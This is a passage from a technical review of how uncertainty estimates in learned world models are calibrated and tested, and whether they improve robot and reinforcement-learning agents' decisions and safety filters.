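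They start with any score u(x) that tries to predict this error, such as a scaled ensemble disagreement. For each of n calibration cases they compute the excess, e − u(x), and sort the excesses from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate α, the bound on a new case is

B(x) = u(x) + the k-th smallest excess, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and any negative bound becomes zero. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest excess is 0.3 and a new case has a score of 0.2, the bound is 0.5.

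The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The error exceeds the bound only if the new excess comes 19th or 20th, which happens at most 2 times in 20. This holds even if u is a poor score, although the bound may then be too wide to be useful. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n and the bound is infinite. A safety filter that allows a 1% risk needs at least 99 cases. (Singh's rescaling of the robot model at each horizon is similar, but uses ratios of error to disagreement instead of differences.)

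In Zhu and colleagues' method, the agent adopts the new behaviour only if its predicted advantage exceeds the bound plus an allowance for sampling error. In small simulated worlds with 16 states, this reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 decisions.

The guarantee applies to the full set of proposals an agent considers, so the failure rate among the proposals it accepts can be higher. Suppose the bound fails on 10% of proposals and the agent accepts 20% of them. If every failure falls among the accepted proposals, half of those could be harmful. Zhu and colleagues derive this limit. The optimizer's curse, described in the section on test data, makes failures more likely to fall among the accepted proposals. An evaluator should therefore measure coverage separately on those proposals.

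### When the policy changes

The rank argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution meet this requirement. A policy update breaks exchangeability because the new policy visits other states and chooses other actions. Refitting the model also changes the errors. Zhu and colleagues treat the model, the current behaviour and the procedure for choosing candidates as part of each case, so a change in any of them requires new calibration data.

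Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much coverage can fall when the actions change. Using a released DINO-WM model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm, they drew calibration data mostly from small arm movements and test data mostly from large ones. The model and the arm's physics stayed the same, but the share of test errors within a 90% bound fell to 55.0%.

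Mittal and Gupta weighted each calibration transition by its probability under the new actions divided by its probability under the old ones, and coverage recovered to 91.0%. When they instead estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of actions, coverage was 90.9%. Fitting the classifier doesn't require outcomes, so an evaluator could do it as soon as the new policy's states and actions are known.

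Weighting reduces the information in the calibration data, because a few transitions receive most of the weight. At the strongest shift, 500 weighted transitions held about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five raised the equivalent number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

The test was also easier than a real policy update. Mittal and Gupta gave the classifier the size of the movement, the one feature that defined the shift, but a new policy may differ from the old one in many ways. Their guarantee covers a single step and fails if the dynamics change or if the new policy takes actions that never appear in the old data. For predictions more than one step ahead, the weights must also account for changes in which states the policy visits.

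*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead restricts the planner to a region that contains most of the calibration data, and computes a conformal bound on the error in predicted features. This avoids the most unfamiliar states, but the planner may still favour the places inside the region where the model is least accurate.

Ordinary recalibration, like an unweighted bound, can fail on data unlike those used to fit it. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) shows this for models of atoms and molecules. For one group of models tested on unfamiliar systems, a correction fitted on familiar data lowered the calibration error for epistemic uncertainty from 1.49 to 0.35 but raised the error for total uncertainty from 0.319 to 0.508. The correction also transferred poorly to energies outside the familiar range. The new test set should therefore come from the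 conditions where the agent will use the model, even if the correction looks perfect on data like those used to fit it.

### Adjusting the bound during a run

An agent can also correct its bound as it acts. Cao and Bansal do this with a safety filter for image-based world models. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted features and those of the new camera image. It sets a radius from the errors observed so far, then evaluates the next action by the worst outcome within that radius of the predicted features. If recent predictions have been poor, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

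The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the level of that quantile changes after every step. Cao and Bansal aim for the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps, and the filter starts with the 80% quantile. The level rises by four percentage points when the error exceeds the radius and falls by one when it doesn't. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the radius on 20% of steps.

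This rule keeps the miss rate near its target even when the data are not exchangeable. With these settings, the miss rate over T steps differs from the 20% target by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps but 17 points over 100 steps. The guarantee is therefore weak for short tasks.

It also requires a radius that can grow without limit. Cao and Bansal cap theirs because a very large radius would include features that match no physical state. They set the cap from separate calibration trajectories, so the guarantee for the capped radius again depends on exchangeability. They note that the filter can break this condition if it makes the robot perform recovery movements that the calibration trajectories lack.

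On the simulated car, where ensemble disagreement had given no warning, the observed error rose sharply as the car entered the fast zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. On the real arm with the tomato, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded failures while feeding the world model out-of-date images. Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter. They mainly report the number of failures and rescues, not how often the error stayed within the radius.

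The filter can adjust to an error only after the robot has taken the step, so it helps when errors grow some time before an accident, as they did with the car, but not when the first wrong prediction causes the accident. An average miss rate can hide this delay. Over 1,000 steps, a filter could meet its 20% target and still miss on all of the first ten steps after a floor becomes slippery. A test should report the miss rate just after each change separately from the average over the run.

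## Whether better uncertainty scores mean better decisions

A model can pass every test in the preceding sections without improving its agent's results, because uncertainty estimates help only if they improve some of the agent's choices. Lu et al. and Malik et al. reported higher returns with better estimates, but other things may have improved too. A few studies compare direct scores with agents' results more closely, but their findings differ on which score matters.

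### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 dynamics models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. They ran the PETS planner with each model and compared the reward the planner earned with the model's log-likelihood. Reward tended to be higher for models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour, but it showed no clear trend with likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states and actions. A model has to be accurate mainly near the path the planner takes, and most of the widely spread data lie elsewhere.

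They also deliberately damaged a good cart-pole model. An optimiser adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while keeping the likelihood high. The reward fell from 176 to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. An evaluator who saw only the likelihood would therefore have preferred the damaged model, though ordinary training may rarely produce a model like this.

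Lambert and colleagues called the problem objective mismatch, because training optimises prediction while the user wants reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies. Many of them train models to get the values of states right instead of every detail of the next state. These are ways to train a model, so they don't show which score an evaluator should trust.

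Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, show that planning success can depend more on which variables a model predicts badly than on its total error. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the 12 state variables matter for this task, and the rest include the position of a wandering distractor. Two models had almost the same total error, but the errors of one were all in the irrelevant variables. The planner reached the goal in 97% of trials with that model and in 37% with the other. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant variables. The planner used only the relevant variables, so the direction of this result was certain in advance. In most real tasks nobody knows exactly which variables are relevant, and the paper's attempt to estimate the variables'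 weights from a learned model failed.

Further gains in accuracy can also fail to improve planning. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training LeWorldModel on Push-T, the block-pushing task. In the first epoch, the one-step error fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. The error kept falling over the next four epochs in all three runs, but across those checkpoints its correlation with success was −0.01. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because one evaluation of 50 trials can't detect differences below about four to seven percentage points. The success rate of an unchanged model varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds.

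Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error can mean choosing the wrong one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which reproduces LeWorldModel on a navigation task, found that ranking three models by one-step error gave the correct order for nearby goals, but the model with the lowest error was the worst of the three for distant goals.

### Five models and one planner on Acrobot

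Most of this work concerns accuracy, but Kégl and colleagues also included calibration because they wanted quick tests on fixed data that would predict how well an agent would perform with a given model. They used Acrobot, a simulated gymnast made of two linked rods with a motor at the joint. The reward is the height of the lower rod, and the simulator has no randomness.

The planner was the same for every model. At each step, it compares 100 random sequences of ten torques and, as in PETS, applies only the first torque of the best one. With a probabilistic model, it averages the reward over five sampled rollouts per sequence. The agent refits its model every 200 steps. In the results, 0% is the reward from random torques and 100% is the reward from the same planner with the true simulator.

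Scores on data from random torques hardly predicted the agent's reward. In the first version of the task, every model explained about 98% of the variance one step ahead, including a linear model with which the agent later earned a reward of 22%. Kégl and colleagues therefore made a harder test set by having a planner that used the linear model choose the torques.

| Model | Likelihood ratio | Outlier rate | Explained variance, 1 step | KS distance, 1 step | Explained variance, 10 steps | Reward |
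|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed variance | 3 | 0.20% | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.04 | 22% |
| Neural network, fixed variance | 25 | 1.76% | 0.96 | 0.193 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Autoregressive, one Gaussian | 120 | 0.56% | 0.57 | 0.047 | 0.13 | 73% |
| Autoregressive, mixture of ten Gaussians | 143 | 0.22% | 0.96 | 0.062 | 0.81 | 96% |
| Joint mixture of ten Gaussians | 137 | 0.40% | 0.84 | 0.072 | 0.57 | 97% |

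*Scores on the harder test set and reward with a fixed planner, for the version of Acrobot that uses raw angles, from Kégl and colleagues. The likelihood ratio compares a model with a fixed Gaussian that ignores the state. Autoregressive models predict the state variables one after another.*

Kégl and colleagues conclude that explained variance at ten steps, which is as far as their planner looks ahead, tracked reward best. In the five rows above, the likelihood ratio does at least as well. With better scores ranked higher, its rank correlation with reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for explained variance at ten steps, 0.5 for the KS distance, 0.1 for explained variance at one step and −0.1 for the outlier rate. These correlations are rough because they come from five models.

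Calibration alone was a poor predictor of reward. The model with the best KS distance earned 73%, well below the two mixtures. The linear model was better calibrated than the neural network with fixed variance but earned about a third as much. In the second version of the task, the linear model had the best one-step KS distance, 0.046, but earned slightly less than random torques. Its predictions ten steps ahead explained less than 4% of the variance, so they were too vague to plan with.

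### When two-peaked predictions matter

The two versions of the task differ only in how the model predicts the angles. In the first, it predicts the raw angle of each rod. The upper rod's angle is 0 when the rod hangs straight down and jumps from π to −π as the rod passes the top.

Suppose the rod is nearly upright and the model can't predict which way it will fall. The next reading will be about 3.1 or about −3.1. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation is centred on 0, which is the rod hanging straight down, and has a standard deviation of 3.1. About a quarter of its draws put the rod within one radian of that position, so the planner scores many simulated futures in which the rod has suddenly dropped. A mixture of Gaussians can instead put a narrow peak at each possible reading.

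In this version, the reward was about 97% with both mixtures and 72% with PETS. PETS also combines several Gaussians, but each network trains on examples of both outcomes, so each predicts the same broad distribution. When the planner used only the autoregressive mixture's mean prediction instead of sampling from its predicted distribution, the reward dropped from 96% to 71%.

In the second version, the model predicts the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly as the rod passes the top. The autoregressive mixture earned 97.7% with sampled predictions and 98.6% with mean predictions, while PETS earned 99.2% and 99.5%. These differences are within the margins of error, so using the uncertainty did not measurably help the planner here.

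Learning a variance still seemed to help during training. A network trained only to minimise squared error earned 96.3%. The best models trained with a likelihood loss earned slightly but significantly more, even when the planner ignored their predicted variance. Kégl and colleagues suspect that a state-dependent variance acts as a regulariser and slows the build-up of errors over a rollout.

Better uncertainty estimates therefore improved decisions only where the average of the possible outcomes was a misleading prediction. These results come from one simulated system. The planner used uncertainty only to sample futures and had no penalty or cut-off based on it, so the study doesn't show whether better calibration would help planners that have one.

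### The same comparison with a penalty

*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* applied the method of Kégl and colleagues to an agent that does use a penalty. On each of four fixed datasets from the one-legged Hopper, it scored the models and then trained MOPO agents inside them.

| Training data | Autoregressive model | Single network | Ensemble |
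|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31 | 18 | 32 |
| Half-trained policy | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Half-trained policy's full training history | 71 | 33 | 29 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 64 | not run | 32 |

*Average return of the best agents over three runs, where a random policy scores about 0 and a fully trained one 100.*

On most datasets, the likelihood ratio and the one-step KS distance correlated best with return. On the half-trained policy's data, the three models had the same order under both metrics as under return. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of three models agree one time in six. On the random policy's data, the ensemble matched the autoregressive model's return even though the ensemble was worse calibrated.

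Ten-step accuracy was a misleading guide to reward here, although it had been one of the best guides on Acrobot. On all three datasets where both models ran, the autoregressive model explained less variance at ten steps than the single network, yet the agent earned more reward with it. The paper suggests that this agent depends mainly on one-step errors because it learns its values from one imagined step at a time. The agent also subtracts the model's predicted standard deviation from the reward at each step, so one-step calibration affects it directly. The Acrobot planner instead compares whole ten-step sequences.

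If this explanation is right, evaluators should score the model over as many steps as the agent relies on. But the study covers a single robot, and according to the paper, some differences "depend on a couple of lucky seeds". The models also differ in their mean predictions, so the differences in returns can't be attributed to calibration alone. Shahid and Fleming's results have the same problem. They report better control when HopCast, their correction method, replaces the ensemble in a planner, but HopCast shifts the predictions as well as setting the interval widths.

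### Certain to collide

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that uncertainty should match prediction error. A user who cares about safety also wants to know whether uncertainty matches danger, and the two can differ completely. Suppose a pendulum model correctly predicts, with zero uncertainty u, that a torque will push the pendulum past the speed its bearings can stand. A penalty of λu is then also zero and does nothing to discourage the torque.

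Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested uncertainty as a warning of danger. A simulated robot crosses a ten-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it senses only by lidar (laser distance measurement) within five metres. The planner compares 50 ten-step action sequences. Each sequence's penalty is mainly the predicted distance to the goal at the end, plus a weight λ times a risk signal. Wang kept the model and planner the same and changed only this signal.

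| Risk signal | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on collision labels | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

*Share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision, from Wang.*

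Penalising disagreement did not prevent collisions, which became more frequent as the penalty grew. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 (0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones). Wang explains that an obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has seen it, so the models disagree more in open areas with little training data. All four world models in the study also passed an overall calibration check, so that check would not have revealed their failure as a warning of danger.

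The increase in collisions is less certain than the lack of benefit. Wang reports no statistical test of the rise from 26% to 34%. If the episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. An AUC of 0.60 also means that disagreement tended to be slightly higher before collisions than elsewhere, so one might expect the penalty to help a little. Wang suggests that the penalty pushed the robot out of open but unpredictable areas into narrow, predictable passages near obstacles. Wang also does not make clear which model the comparison used, because the 26% baseline matches none of the four models' collision rates, which range from 12% to 38%.

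The best alternatives had more information about the obstacles. The distance signal's AUC of 1.00 is expected, because the signal uses the obstacles' current positions and a collision is by definition a distance that has become too small. The trained predictor's AUC of 0.97 is harder to explain. Wang lists its inputs as the robot's position, heading, velocities and action, but not the obstacles' positions, which change in every episode. An independent test of this result would be worthwhile.

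The study is also narrow. Wang tested collisions in one simulated arena with a three-member ensemble, and limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change of path can cause a collision. Wang did not test whether disagreement tracked prediction error from state to state, so the study doesn't contradict the correlations that Lu and colleagues found, which concern error rather than danger.

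An uncertainty estimate can still be useful for safety if the agent also has a definition of failure. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* explains that the filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* keeps the agent out of uncertain regions and also rules out actions that lead to a listed failure, such as falling over. The paper reports that this reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. The filter needs both conditions because an action that the model is certain will cause a fall would pass the uncertainty check, and a prediction that an action is safe is weak evidence where the model is unreliable.

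### Predicted risks that real outcomes did not confirm

Even an estimate of the right quantity can fail when an agent relies on it. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked this for distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the whole distribution of future return for each action. Prasad tested only value estimates and does not claim that the results carry over to dynamics models.

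The audit looks for states where the predicted distributions could change a choice between the two best actions. If one action is better at every level of luck, a cautious agent and a bold one will choose the same action. Prasad measures departures from this with

Δ = W − |μ₁ − μ₂|,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean returns and W is the average gap between the two distributions, matched from their worst outcomes to their best. Suppose one action always returns 1 and the other returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The means are equal and W is 1, so Δ is 1, and the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. If the second action always returned 2, W and the difference in means would both be 1, and Δ would be 0.

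Prasad trained 33 agents on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, then tested each agent's predictions in 49 states with a range of predicted Δ. Prasad restarted the game from each state, ran each of the two actions 2,000 times, and compared the real returns with the predictions. Among the states in the top 2% for predicted Δ, between 40% and 95% of the predicted trade-offs were refuted, depending on the game and algorithm. After correction for multiple tests, no trade-off was confirmed in any of the 1,617 states. The clearest errors came from Breakout games in which the ball was already lost. Both actions always led to the same return, but the network still predicted that one was riskier.

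The audit can detect real trade-offs. On an artificial task with gambles of known size, it confirmed 97% of the states tested, and the predicted and true values of Δ had a correlation of 0.92.

The effect on decisions varied by game. Prasad's test was to pick the action with the better average over its worst tenth of outcomes. In Breakout, using one algorithm's predictions gave the right action in 81% of the most strongly flagged states, compared with 44% for a rule based only on mean return. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Prasad found no sign by which a user could tell beforehand whether the predictions would help or hurt in a given game.

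Prasad also tried to recalibrate Δ by fitting an increasing function from predicted to real values. On the artificial task, the corrected predictions kept almost all the genuine trade-offs. On the Atari games, the correction reduced the number of refuted predictions only by shrinking the largest predictions to 12–22% of their size, and the corrected predictions identified no real trade-offs. They passed the check because they no longer predicted any risk worth acting on. The pendulum model that predicted a 60% chance of staying upright whichever way the agent pushed had the same fault.

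### Testing at the point of decision

Prasad recommends finding the decisions that a model's uncertainty would change and checking them against real outcomes. The test could run as follows for a dynamics model with an uncertainty penalty.

1. Run the agent and save the simulator's full state at each decision.
2. At each saved state, let the planner choose once with the penalty and once with λ = 0. Keep the states where the choices differ.
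3. Sample from these states, including some where the penalty only just changed the choice.
4. From each sampled state, run both choices many times in the simulator, each followed by the same policy.
5. Compare the real outcomes, such as return or collisions, with the difference that the model predicted.
6. Report how often the penalty changed the choice, how often the change helped, and by how much.

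Suppose a pendulum planner predicts a reward of 11 for a hard push, with an uncertainty of 3, and a reward of 10 for a gentle push, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 8 and 9.5, so the planner switches from the hard push to the gentle one. If the gentle push really earns 10 on average, the switch raises the average reward by 4 when the hard push really earns 6, but lowers it by 1 when the hard push earns 11. If the uncertainty were 3 for both pushes, the planner would still choose the hard one, even if that estimate were badly wrong.

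If the method uses a cut-off, the evaluator compares the choices made with and without it. If the method samples futures, the evaluator compares its choices with those made by planning on the mean prediction, as in the Acrobot experiments. If the uncertainty affects only policy training, the evaluator can train a second policy without it and look for states where the two policies act differently.

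Two mistakes led Prasad to convincing but wrong conclusions in early versions of the audit. The first was copying the simulator's random number generator along with the simulator, which made every rollout replay the same future. Each copy needs a new random seed. The second was using a fixed threshold to confirm predicted trade-offs. With 200 rollouts per action, two thirds of the predicted trade-offs passed the threshold, but all of those were noise. Comparing two halves of a single action's rollouts shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

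The number of rollouts needed depends on how rare the bad outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 5% and 20%, an evaluator needs roughly 70 rollouts per action. For rates of 1% and 3%, the number is about 760. Running that many is easy in most simulators but rarely possible on a real robot. If both actions are safe enough to try, the robot could instead pick between them at random whenever they differ, and the evaluator could compare the results over many trials.

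As a control, the evaluator can shuffle the uncertainty estimates among states and repeat the test. The shuffled estimates keep the same sizes but no longer match the situations, which helps to show whether any benefit comes from the estimates themselves. Prasad did this with the predicted trade-offs in one algorithm's audits. The real returns refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79% of the originals, so the network placed its strongest predictions no better than chance.

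An agent can also avoid harm by refusing to act, so Wang and colleagues' survey of safe world models recommends reporting the share of plans that the system rejects or shortens, along with return and safety violations. Wang's study lists only collision rates for each risk signal, so a reader can't tell whether the robot with the distance signal still reached its goal as often.

The results of a decision test apply only to the planner, penalty weight and policy tested, so the test needs repeating when any of them changes. If the penalty often makes choices worse, the direct scores can help find the reason. Poor ranking of errors in the affected states suggests that the uncertainty estimate is at fault. If the ranking is good there, λ may be too large, or the danger may have little to do with prediction error, as in Wang's arena.
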